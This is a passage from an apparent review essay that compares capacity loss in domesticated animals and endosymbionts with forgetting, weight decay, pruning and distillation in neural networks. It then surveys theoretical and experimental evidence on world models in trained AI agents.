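In 2014 Adam Wilkins, Richard Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed such a cause. Neural crest cells move through the early embryo and form pigment cells, parts of the face and the inner part of the adrenal glands, which releases stress hormones. They suggested that selection for tameness favours animals with slightly fewer or less active neural crest cells, because these animals have weaker stress responses. White patches and shorter snouts would follow as side effects. Signals from neural crest cells also influence how the forebrain grows, although the brain does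 not develop from them.

Breeding experiments support a link between tameness and the other traits. Within a few generations, Belyaev's foxes developed white patches and their breeding season changed. The junglefowl paper reports similar results from selection on mink, rats and chickens. Wolves and cattle could have undergone the same process thousands of years ago.

Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged the fox evidence in 2020. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that Canadian fur farmers had bred since the late nineteenth century, and those animals already had some of the supposedly new traits. Lord and colleagues also argued that few domestic species have the whole set of traits. *The neural crest cell hypothesis* adds that the core traits have changed in almost every domestic animal, but not always in the same direction, and that the genetic evidence for a common cause is weaker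 than it first appears.

Wilkins and his co-authors replied in 2021 that a syndrome is a tendency and that no species needs to have every trait. This is a fair answer to the objection that the traits are not universal, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a species that lacks a trait no longer counts against it. *The taming of the neural crest* rejects a single explanation for all domestic mammals but considers changes in the neural crest a possible source of several of their traits.

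Selection for tameness changed the foxes' behaviour without shrinking their brains, which counts against any strong version of domestication syndrome. In chickens, pleiotropy or direct selection on the parts of the brain involved in fear could explain the reduction in brain size. Either way, the smaller brain would result from what breeders selected for, and would not show that an animal can manage without a model of its surroundings.

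### Do smaller brains model the world less well?

A brain can shrink without losing any ability to predict. Pohle and colleagues note that domestication has particularly reduced the parts of the brain that process sight, sound and smell. This reduction and the smaller amygdala suggest that domestic animals have lost some sensory processing and fear. Researchers have to test what the animals can learn and predict to find out whether the animals' models of the world are worse.

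#### Guinea pigs in a water maze

Domestic guinea pigs have brains about 13% smaller for their body size than those of wild cavies. In 2010 Lars Lewejohann and colleagues tested both in a water maze, a pool with a platform hidden just below the surface. Once an animal has learned where the platform is, it can use landmarks around the pool to swim straight there. This requires a model of its surroundings, because the animal can't see the platform.

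The animals were 35 to 45 days old. Both domestic guinea pigs and wild cavies learned to find the platform, but the guinea pigs learned significantly faster, in both sexes. Only the guinea pigs showed a significant memory of the platform's position. The wild cavies found it by other search strategies.

This is strong evidence that domestic guinea pigs can still form spatial models, but it does not establish that their models are generally better than those of wild cavies. Wild cavies may find the pool and the handling more frightening, which could affect how they search, and a small pool has little in common with the grassland where they must avoid predators.

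#### Wolves and dogs

Michelle Lampe and colleagues (2017) tested 12 wolves, 14 dogs that lived in packs under the same conditions as the wolves, and 12 pet dogs. The animals chose between containers, one of which held food. In some trials a person indicated the right container by looking and pointing. In others, the animals had to use a physical clue, such as the noise food makes when someone shakes its container.

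Wolves used the physical clues better than dogs did, while all three groups did about equally well with the social ones. Pet dogs and pack dogs performed similarly on the physical task, so living in a human home does not seem to explain the difference. Inferring hidden food from a noise requires some knowledge of how objects behave, so this result is the closest thing to evidence that a domestic animal has lost part of its model of the world, though it comes from small groups and one kind of task.

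Dogs may also do worse because they try less hard without help. In 2015 Monique Udell gave wolves, pet dogs and shelter dogs two minutes to open a puzzle box containing food. When alone or with a person who did not encourage them, on average 80% of the wolves succeeded, compared with only 5% of the dogs. The wolves were also more persistent. Encouragement made the dogs spend more time on the box, but only moderately increased their success.

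Tests that involve people can favour dogs. In a 2021 study, Hannah Salomons and colleagues compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies that had had more human contact than most of the dogs. When a person indicated which bowl held food, 17 of 31 dog puppies chose correctly more often than chance would predict, but none of 26 wolf puppies did. The two groups did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control. Following a gesture may require only sensing, since the signal is present when the puppy chooses. But the result shows that either dogs or wolves can have the advantage, depending on the task.

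#### Guppies bred for brain size

Domestic animals differ from wild ones in temperament, diet and experience, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of brain size. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues avoided much of this problem by breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. By 2013, after two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed in brain size by about 9%. Females from the large-brained lines were better at learning to use the number of symbols on a card to find food.

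Later experiments found that larger brains helped in some tasks but not in others. In 2018 Séverine Buechel and colleagues trained female guppies to choose one of two colours for food, then switched the rewarded colour. Large- and small-brained fish learned the original rule equally well, but large-brained fish adapted better to the switch. In another experiment, researchers released 4,800 guppies into artificial streams with a predatory fish. Large-brained females survived about 13% more often than small-brained females, but brain size did not affect males' survival.

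Larger brains also had drawbacks. The large-brained lines had smaller guts and about 19% fewer young in their first brood. Garamszegi and colleagues cite a further experiment, without predators, in which large-brained guppies had substantially shorter lives. A keeper who removes predators could therefore turn a large brain from an advantage into a disadvantage. External maintenance would then cause selection for smaller brains.

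In 2013, Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the number test measured general cognitive ability. The later experiments partly answer this, because the fish also differed in other situations. The guppies show that a smaller brain can make an animal learn less well within one species. But this result can't be applied directly to domestic mammals, because breeders have changed the proportions of their brains as well as the size. Guinea pigs have smaller brains than wild cavies, and the difference is proportionally larger than the one between the two sets of guppies, yet the guinea pigs learned the maze faster.

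### Applying the four checks

Domestic animals pass the first check, but the amount of care they receive does not predict the loss well. Laboratory mice depend on people for everything, yet the only comparison Balcarcel and colleagues found for them showed no reduction in brain size after more than 100 years of laboratory breeding. Llamas still live much as their wild relatives do, but their brains are about 15% smaller.

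The clearest losses in domestic animals are in total brain size and in the regions that process fear and sensory information. No study has identified a specific internal model of the environment that a domestic species has lost. Dogs' weaker use of physical clues may be an example, but differences in persistence or attention could also explain it.

Relaxed selection is still a plausible cause of smaller brains in domestic animals, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other possible causes. The junglefowl and guppy results show that selection can change brain size within ten generations. If selection shrank the brains of domestic animals, we can't infer from their smaller brains how long an unused brain region would last without selection against it.

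Domestic animals differ most from endosymbionts on the fourth check. Aphids need *Buchnera* mainly for its chemistry, but people have kept some animals for what they can learn and do. Trainability in dogs depends partly on the cortex, which is larger in modern breeds. Breeders select homing pigeons for finding their way home, and *The cerebellar anatomy of red junglefowl and white leghorn chickens* lists them among the domestic birds that have some larger brain regions than wild strains. A homing pigeon gets food and shelter from its keeper, but it can only do its job if it knows where it is and which way to fly.

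## Whether the causes of biological loss operate in trained AI systems

The losses in bacteria, cavefish and domestic animals are relevant to AI only if their causes also operate in trained networks, and some do. Further training can degrade a skill that the new data don't exercise, much as mutations can disable an unused gene. But ordinary training puts little pressure on a network to drop a skill to save resources, and a network cannot lose skills once its weights stop changing.

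### How training compares with evolution

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training starts from random weights. At each step, the training program runs a batch of text through the network and calculates the loss, which for one token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next in the text. It then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and uses gradient descent to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of these moves.

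Organisms, like the digital organisms described earlier, evolve by random mutation, and nothing calculates in advance which changes would help. Yet the two processes are closer than they look. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that mutating a network's weights at random and selecting among the mutations is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise, as long as the mutations are small. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes a more general law by the biologist Steven Frank, which puts both processes in the form

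Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*.

Here Δ*θ* is the change in the weights or traits, *f* is the force towards better performance, *M* determines how the system responds to that force, *b* is a bias and *ξ* is noise. Selection relaxes when *f* no longer acts on a capacity, which leaves it exposed to bias and noise. When selection favours losing the capacity, *f* acts against it.

| | Organism | Network in training | Network with frozen weights |
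|---|---|---|---|
| What damages an unused capacity | Mutation, and genetic drift in small populations | Weight decay and further training | Nothing |
| What the capacity costs to keep | Energy and materials | Parameters that other capacities could use, and computation | Computation |
| What is still selected | What the host or keeper needs, and survival | Whatever lowers the loss | Nothing, because the weights cannot change |
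| Where the capacity came from | An ancestor that maintained itself | Earlier training, which began with random weights | Earlier training |

Organisms and networks differ most in whether losing an unused capacity saves resources. A bacterium that stops making an unneeded protein saves materials and may grow faster. In an ordinary network, a weight of zero takes as much computation as any other weight, and the training loss doesn't include the computation needed to run the network, so training doesn't reward a network for needing less. Capacities do compete for a limited number of weights. This may be one reason why, as *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports, larger models trained on less text are easier to fine-tune.

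### Frozen weights

Developers usually freeze a model's weights when they release it. The weights then stay the same for every answer, so a skill that nobody uses for ten years is as good as it was at release. The closest biological equivalent is the frozen *E. coli* samples from Lenski's evolution experiment, which keep their ancestral capacities while their descendants evolve.

External maintenance can even protect a frozen model from loss. The aphid apparently doesn't make up for *Buchnera*'s missing DNA repair, but people can compare a damaged weight file with a backup and restore it exactly.

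A frozen model can become wrong as the world changes, even though nothing in it has decayed. Developers often train a new version starting from the old weights, and some systems keep learning while in use. Unused skills can erode during either kind of further training.

### How fast an unused weight shrinks

Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the program subtracts *γλθ* from each weight *θ* after the gradient update. Here *γ* is the learning rate and *λ* is the strength of the decay, usually 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.0003, the decay multiplies each weight by 1 − 0.0003 × 0.1 = 0.99997 at each step. A weight that receives no other update halves in ln 2/0.00003, or about 23,000 steps.

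*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that pretraining OLMo 2 7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights, took about 930,000 steps. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text. The learning rate fell from its peak during this stage and averaged about 0.0002, so a weight that received no gradient updates would have halved about 27 times through weight decay, to roughly a hundred-millionth of its original size.

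Weight decay resembles deletion bias in bacteria, which removes DNA unless selection preserves it. *Learning to Forget* (2026) treats weight decay as a way to forget when old data never return. But decay is strongest in pretraining, when the data are so varied that few broad skills go unused, and it is often weak in later stages, when the data are narrower. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists settings for a smaller OLMo 2 model under which decay would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by about 8% in the second stage of training. Decay was set to zero in the supervised fine-tuning that followed.

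Halving a weight doesn't necessarily halve a skill, because most skills depend on many weights. Training on one skill can also preserve weights that another uses, much as pleiotropy preserves genes. Weight decay can also help a model learn. Han and colleagues found that models pretrained with more of it than usual learned new tasks better afterwards.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared the forgetting expected from weight decay with the forgetting observed in a small language model. The model was trained on test questions, some of them repeated 144 times, and then on other text. After another 12.5 billion tokens, it did no better on these questions than on new ones. Stronger decay made it forget faster, but it always forgot faster than decay alone would predict, and it forgot even without decay, so new updates must have overwritten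 old ones. When the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the model never forgot the questions completely.

The same effect appeared in OLMo-7B, an earlier model. Training on each test question four times raised its scores by 17 percentage points on average, and 25,000 further training steps removed 87% of that gain. The lost gain came from memorizing particular questions, so the experiment is weak evidence about broader skills that many different texts exercise.

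### What fine-tuning does to unused skills

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data, so it often leaves a network with skills it no longer uses. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language whose grammar offered six ways to expand each symbol. They trained networks on the whole language, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six.

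The networks soon stopped producing the three missing expansions almost entirely. But when these expansions appeared in the preceding text, the networks could still use them to predict what came next. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

The researchers varied the learning rate, *γ*, to find the causes. If updates keep moving a weight in the same direction, the distance it moves is proportional to *γt*, where *t* is the number of steps. If the updates are random, they partly cancel, and the distance is proportional to *γ*√*t*. With a third of the learning rate, a steady push needs three times as many steps to have the same effect, while random noise needs nine times as many. The networks stopped producing the missing expansions on the timescale expected from a steady push, and lost the underlying knowledge on the timescale expected from random noise.

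The early change resembles selection for the loss of a trait. Predicting an expansion that was missing from the new data increased the training loss, so training acted against that prediction. The later erosion resembles relaxed selection. It continued at the same pace when the researchers changed the training loss to stop penalising outputs that were already very unlikely. Random updates damaged the stored knowledge because nothing in the new data preserved it. Luo and colleagues call this drift, but a single network has no population, so the erosion is closer to mutation accumulation than to genetic drift.

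Strong weight decay made the erosion happen earlier, while a steady pull towards the original weights delayed or prevented it. Neither changed how quickly the networks stopped producing the missing expansions.

Luo and colleagues also trained a network on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. It almost stopped producing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only later. They saw a similar delay only in some cases in two larger code-writing models, so the pattern may be less clear outside small networks.

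#### Erased or quickly relearned?

How quickly a network relearns a skill helps to show whether the skill was still there. The English-French network recovered French immediately if French returned to the data before the representations had deteriorated, and much more slowly afterwards. In the artificial language, networks that had only stopped producing the missing expansions relearned most levels of the grammar much faster than untrained networks learned them. After the later erosion, which was tested in a single network, this advantage remained only at the highest level. *Lost but not erased* (2026) similarly found that speech models relearned a forgotten first language faster than models that had never encountered it.

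The *E. coli* that stopped preparing for maltose could still digest it. Similarly, when a network no longer produces French, that is weak evidence that it has lost its knowledge of French.

Forgetting can also be a side effect of learning something else, as in pleiotropy. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a network facts about two groups of invented people, such as their home towns, with each group's answers drawn from a separate list. They then trained it only on new people whose answers came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though that group never reappeared in the data, and then slowly declined.

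The collapse occurred because learning the new facts shifted the network's internal states for all the facts in the same direction, towards answers on the second list. Subtracting this common shift removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The decline came from changes specific to each fact, which built up as training continued.

Recall of old facts collapsed similarly in OLMo 2 1B, which had learned them from ordinary text. It recovered during training on arbitrary facts about invented people, but not during training on real products, whose names gave hints about their makers. In both cases, removing one direction from each weight update restored much of the lost recall, so much of the knowledge that seemed erased was still in the weights. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

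Developers can also keep an old skill under selection by mixing old training data into the new. This works like purifying selection, and both *Forgetting in Language Models* and *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) report that it reduces forgetting. The training method also matters. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared two ways of adapting a language model to science questions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, disrupted more of its existing circuits than reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. But the model learned the new task more slowly with reinforcement learning.

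### What pruning and distillation remove

Pruning removes weights or whole layers from a trained network, usually to make it cheaper to run. It is the closest equivalent to selection for loss that saves resources, as in the streamlining of ocean bacteria. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) tested ten models and found that factual question answering collapsed in almost all of them once pruning exceeded 40–50%, while reasoning declined most gradually. The proposed explanation is that the circuits for recalling facts have less redundancy.

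Pruning doesn't always remove facts first. *GPTailor* (2025) reports that after another method removed about a quarter of Llama 3 8B in whole layers, the model's score fell from 75% to 31% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and from 65% to 36% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Guessing would score 25% on either test. These losses don't show that the skills had become unnecessary. In ocean bacteria, selection acts on deletions over many generations, while pruning can remove a quarter of a network at once and damage skills that people still want.

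Distillation trains a smaller "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that students acquired the teacher's general abilities but not most of the examples that only the teacher had memorised. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student can also lack abilities that made the teacher reliable, even when it matches the teacher's main test score.

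When a student model is distilled from a teacher model, abilities that the distillation data doesn't involve can be lost. This resembles relaxed selection, because nothing in the data maintains those abilities, but it can happen much faster. Organisms copy their unused genes along with the rest, so neutral mutation takes many generations to remove them. A student that starts from random weights receives only what it can learn from the teacher's outputs. If those outputs never involve a skill, the skill can disappear in one round of distillation because the student never develops it.

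### Keeping a model and developing one

Evolutionary losses occur in lineages whose ancestors had the lost capacity, so they are poor evidence about whether pretraining, which starts from random weights, will produce a model of the environment. They are more relevant to whether a network keeps such a model when later training no longer uses it.

The distinction between organisms that lose capacities and networks that never acquire them has limits. Fine-tuning begins with a network that already has many capacities, so a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version are like an ancestor and its descendant, although the network never had to maintain itself. Some biological cases also concern capacities that may never have developed. *E. coli* may never have had a link from galactose to maltose, just as a network may never learn a prediction that does not lower its loss.

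### Prediction as the selected function

Pretraining selects a language model directly for prediction, whereas *Buchnera* can make amino acids for its aphid without predicting much. If a text describes a glass falling onto a stone floor, a network that doubles the probability it gives to the correct next word, "broke", lowers its loss on that word by log 2, or about 0.69. Gradient descent therefore favours internal structure that improves prediction, whether or not the network has to maintain itself. If selected functions tend to survive, as they have in many endosymbionts, prediction should be among the last things a language model loses while this training continues.

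A network may be able to predict that a falling glass "broke" from patterns in the wording alone, so whether it also represents glasses and floors has to be tested separately. Later training can also change what is selected for. If reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers to mathematics problems, it relaxes selection on any knowledge of falling glasses that doesn't help solve those problems.

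Other AI systems may not need to predict. A spam filter can often classify a message without information about what will arrive next, whereas a weather-forecasting system has to predict. People maintain both, so external maintenance cannot explain why one needs to predict and the other may not.

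## World models in AI systems that others maintain

Theoretical and experimental evidence counts against the idea that external maintenance removes world models or stops them from forming. If it did, AI systems should have poor ones. In AI, a world model is a model of an environment that predicts how states follow from earlier states and actions. Theorists have worked out what an agent must have learned to succeed at certain tasks, and experimenters have looked for world models inside trained networks. The models that experimenters find are often narrower than one might expect.

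### What success at varied goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that does well at enough different multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. The proof applies to environments with a finite number of states, where the agent always knows which state it is in. *P* is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. For example, a delivery robot that pushes a sticky door might get through with *P* = 0.7.

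A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate, *δ*, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a *δ* of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time.

If the agent meets this standard for all goals up to depth *n*, an observer can work out an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability just from the actions the agent chooses. The error is at most

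|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

With *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/3.6), or about 0.37, at depth 5 and √(0.5/44.1), or about 0.11, at depth 50. Even a poor agent, with a failure rate of 0.9, must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough, because the bound falls to 0.11 at a depth of about 440.

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose the robot must try the door ten times, and can aim either to get through at most *r* times or to get through more than *r* times. The two goals require different first moves, so its first move reveals its choice. When *r* is 3, a good robot aims for more than 3, because it gets through seven times on average. It switches when *r* reaches 7, because "at most 7" is then more likely. If a perfect robot switches at 7, *P*, its chance of getting through on each attempt, must be between about 0.64 and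 0.74. More attempts narrow this range, but the range is wider if the robot sometimes picks the worse bet.

This sense of "model" is stricter than the one in the good regulator theorem or the free energy principle because the estimates have to match the real probabilities, so a simple object like a doorstop would not qualify as having one.

The bound allows large relative errors for rare events. If *P* is 0.001, with the same *δ* and a depth of 50, the error can be as large as 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability, so the agent could act as if the event never happens. Some threats to an animal's life are rare, so being good at everyday goals does not guarantee a model of them.

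Richens and colleagues also proved that agents with only immediate goals do not need a world model. An agent that only has to bring about the right state at the next step can act optimally if it knows which action is most likely to do so. Given two actions, it would choose the first whether their chances of success were 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1, so an observer could not work out the probabilities from its choices.

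Neither theorem assumes that the agent maintains itself. Richens and colleagues mention survival only in their discussion, where they give the risk of death as one reason an agent might have to succeed at the first attempt. A robot that charges itself and a robot that people charge need equally accurate models if they are equally good at the same goals.

The result is about information in the agent's choices. It does not show that the agent uses a model to plan, or where in a network the model is.

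### Less capable agents and hidden states

Real agents seldom do well at everything, and small shortfalls compound. If a robot is 1% less likely than the best possible robot to complete each sub-goal, it will achieve 50-step goals 61% as often and 500-step goals less than 1% as often. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *World Models in Pieces*. If an agent chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone and is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is some sufficiently deep goal on which it will fail more often than that.

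They therefore looked at one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that test a particular transition, its model of that transition must be accurate, even if it does badly on other goals. With *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 and a depth of 50, their bound on the error is about 0.04, compared with 0.11 in the original theorem. But to identify these transitions, the observer must already have a good estimate of their true probabilities.

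Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door in a 625-position maze at transitions that had passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often went round in circles when looking for the pen and paper. The researchers had built the agent to plan from a model based on limited data, so the experiment shows that the test can find the accurate parts of a model. It doesn't show that agents develop models unaided.

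*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state of their environment. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between two opposite bets would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet no one could learn anything about *P* from its choices.

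The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. The goals concern what actually happens, such as whether the robot got through the door, even if the robot cannot tell. Because delay is not penalized, the robot can wander at random until it reaches the door, and it only has to know which bet is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent whose sensors always gave the same reading could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume instead that the environment can be reset, so an observer can recreate a situation and test the agent repeatedly. They show that the agent must then be able to predict its observations.

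An agent may also have to work out which environment it is in. Suppose a robot works in two buildings with identical junctions, but has to turn left to reach the lift in one and right in the other. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the robot does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory at the junction must differ between the two buildings. If the lift is on the left in both, the theorem does not require the robot to tell the buildings apart, even if they differ in other ways.

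### One goal or many?

Survival could be the single goal that makes an agent learn about its world. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) worked out how much the best policy for one goal reveals about the environment. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, the best policy reveals exactly *S* log₂ *A* bits, where *S* is the number of states and *A* the number of actions.

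With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. A full description of such an environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities, so the policy contains only a small part of it. The figure is the same for any reward that differs between states. An agent rewarded for staying alive therefore needs no more information than one rewarded for keeping a lamp lit, and slightly less if one of the states is death, because the choice of action doesn't matter there.

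On this calculation, survival in a complicated world can still require a lot of knowledge because the world has many states and the agent has many possible actions. The calculation covers only optimal agents, and an animal can survive without being optimal.

### Looking inside trained networks

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a second small network, to predict the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe was wrong about only 1.7% of the squares.

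A probe can find information that a network does not use, so Li and colleagues also changed Othello-GPT's internal activity to represent a board on which one piece had changed colour. Othello-GPT then predicted moves legal on the altered board, with an average of about 0.1 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 for the same board without the change to its activity.

A representation of the board describes only its current state, while a world model must also predict the results of actions. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues found evidence that comes closer to showing such prediction in an agent that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. From the agent's internal activity, the researchers could tell where it would later move and which way it would push the boxes. When they changed this activity, the agent followed a different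 plan.

Richens and colleagues warn that such tests can be circular, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly when someone alters its internal state amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. This is less of a problem if researchers observe the adaptation instead of assuming it, as Li and colleagues did.

### Accurate predictions without the expected model

Despite Othello-GPT's success, a network that predicts well may not have the model a person would use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

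The researchers then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, this should have been easy. But when they searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found a different, nonsensical law for each of five sets of solar systems. Three of the laws did not involve distance. When they used the same search on a comparison system that was given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, they found the correct law every time.

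Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello games. They randomly labelled each board position 0 or 1, trained each network on a few examples and checked how it labelled the rest. A network that relies on the board position should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 on this and 0.62 on telling different positions apart, on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). A transformer without earlier training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84.

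When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move, which was what its training had rewarded.

Vafa and colleagues' finding does not contradict the work on Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues tested whether a network uses information about the board to choose legal moves, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether it relies on the board when learning something new. A network could do the first without the second.

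#### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with planets partly to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. The network therefore started training with no information about which bins were close together, and it learned only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up.

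They then varied how many past positions the network received as input. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the shape (about 0.9).

Newton's laws help to explain the change. Over a short time step Δ*t*, and for a planet of unit mass,

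next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + force × Δ*t*².

A network that sees only two positions of an orbiting body has to compute something close to the gravitational force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which gave more accurate predictions. Training a network only to predict orbits would therefore do little to favor Newton's method.

A fitted ellipse is still an environmental model, because it supports predictions beyond the present signal, but it is a narrow one that could not predict what would happen if another star passed close by. The experiments used a single planet and a fixed sun. Liu and colleagues probed the network's internal activity but did not alter it, so they did not show that the network used the force to make its predictions.

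Researchers supplied everything these networks needed to run. The networks learned different things depending on the format of the data and the number of positions they had access to, not on who maintained them.

### Grounding in action and the body

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, argue that organisms and current AI systems acquire their world models very differently. Animals learn by acting to stay alive and meet their needs. Most AI systems first learn from data that people have selected, and interact with the world only later, if at all. Many robots run on models built on top of a language model, whereas human language developed on top of existing knowledge of the physical and social world.

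One example is how rats find their way. Some cells in a rat's brain fire when the animal is in a particular place, and others fire when it is at any of several points that form a regular grid across the floor. Much of this system is organised before the rat has explored anything, and movement then aligns it with the rat's surroundings. Some of the same cells become active when a rat adjusts a sound to a target pitch, which suggests that the brain has reused its navigation system to track other things.

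Pezzulo and colleagues also hold that animals must know at least something about their own internal state to regulate it, but they do not think every animal has a rich model of the outside world. Researchers recorded 109 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* while it was held still. The neural activity kept moving through the patterns that normally accompany crawling forward, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues interpret this as a minimal model of the worm's own movements. *C. elegans* has to feed and protect itself, so if they are right, self-maintenance alone does not produce a rich model of the surroundings.

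The grounded view makes predictions that the theorem does not. The theorem applies however an agent was trained, so a network that learned passively but did well enough at varied goals would still have a world model. On the grounded view, passive training should make it harder to do that well, especially when success depends on knowing the effects of one's own actions. Someone who only watches a street could learn that umbrellas go with rain, but to learn that opening an umbrella doesn't cause rain, they would have to try it or learn from someone who had. The grounded view also predicts that agents that regulate themselves will model their own internal state, such as how quickly they use energy.

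A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein supports the part about action. They raised kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a carousel. One kitten walked around, and its movements pulled another in a small basket, so the two saw much the same things. The active kittens learned to put out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid an apparent drop. The passive kittens did so only after some time moving about freely. People fed both groups, so the difference came from moving, not from self-maintenance.

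Text may give a network some of what the passive kittens lacked, because people write about what they did and what happened next. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, suggests that a network can learn about the consequences of actions by predicting the next word in such text, although nobody designed the training for that purpose. The philosopher Holger Lyre goes further in *Understanding AI* (2024), arguing that language models are causally connected to the world, indirectly, through their texts. He treats the world models they develop as the strongest evidence that their words have meaning. But for Pezzulo and colleagues, grounding comes from acting in the world, so a model learned from text alone would still lack it.

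### Upkeep or tasks?

The richness of a system's world model may depend on how much the system has to maintain itself, or on the variety and depth of the tasks that evolution or training selects it for. These two hypotheses are hard to separate in wild animals, because an animal that looks after itself usually has to do many different things.

The evidence so far favours the task hypothesis. Richens and colleagues showed that an agent that succeeds at varied, deep goals must have a world model, without assuming that the agent maintains itself. Harwood and colleagues found that survival has no special status as a goal, and Vafa and colleagues found networks that had learned roughly what their training required. But the theorems apply to agents that already succeed and don't show which kind of training produces them, so self-maintenance could still be an especially good way for an agent to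 become capable.

The task hypothesis also needs a measure of variety that does not depend on the result. If researchers called a task demanding only after finding a rich world model, no result could disprove the hypothesis. They could instead specify the number of goals, their depth and the number of environments before training begins.

Researchers have trained agents that must look after themselves. In Crafter, a game that Danijar Hafner published in 2021 for testing AI agents, the player has to eat, drink and sleep to stay alive while working towards 22 achievements. In 2024 Naoto Yoshida and colleagues trained simulated agents to keep their internal state in balance, and found that the agents' behaviour changed with that state. But an agent that has to find food also has more tasks, so if it develops a richer world model, either the need to maintain itself or the additional tasks could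 explain it.

A fair test would vary upkeep and tasks separately. Researchers could train four groups of simulated delivery robots in the same building for the same number of steps. Two groups would have to return to a dock to recharge their batteries. The other two would have unlimited power but would have to visit the dock equally often to drop off parcels, and a missed delivery would end the run just as a flat battery would. Within each pair, one group would have a few short tasks and the other many long ones. The table shows how well the robots should model the parts of the building away from the dock, according to each hypothesis.

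| | Few short tasks | Many long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited power | Both hypotheses: poor model | Upkeep: poor model. Tasks: rich model |
| Must recharge | Upkeep: rich model. Tasks: poor model | Both hypotheses: rich model |

Researchers could measure the robots' world models by offering the robots bets, as in the proof by Richens and colleagues, and by altering the networks' internal activity. They should test knowledge of the battery separately because, under the grounded view, robots with a battery will learn how fast it runs down even if they learn nothing more about the building.

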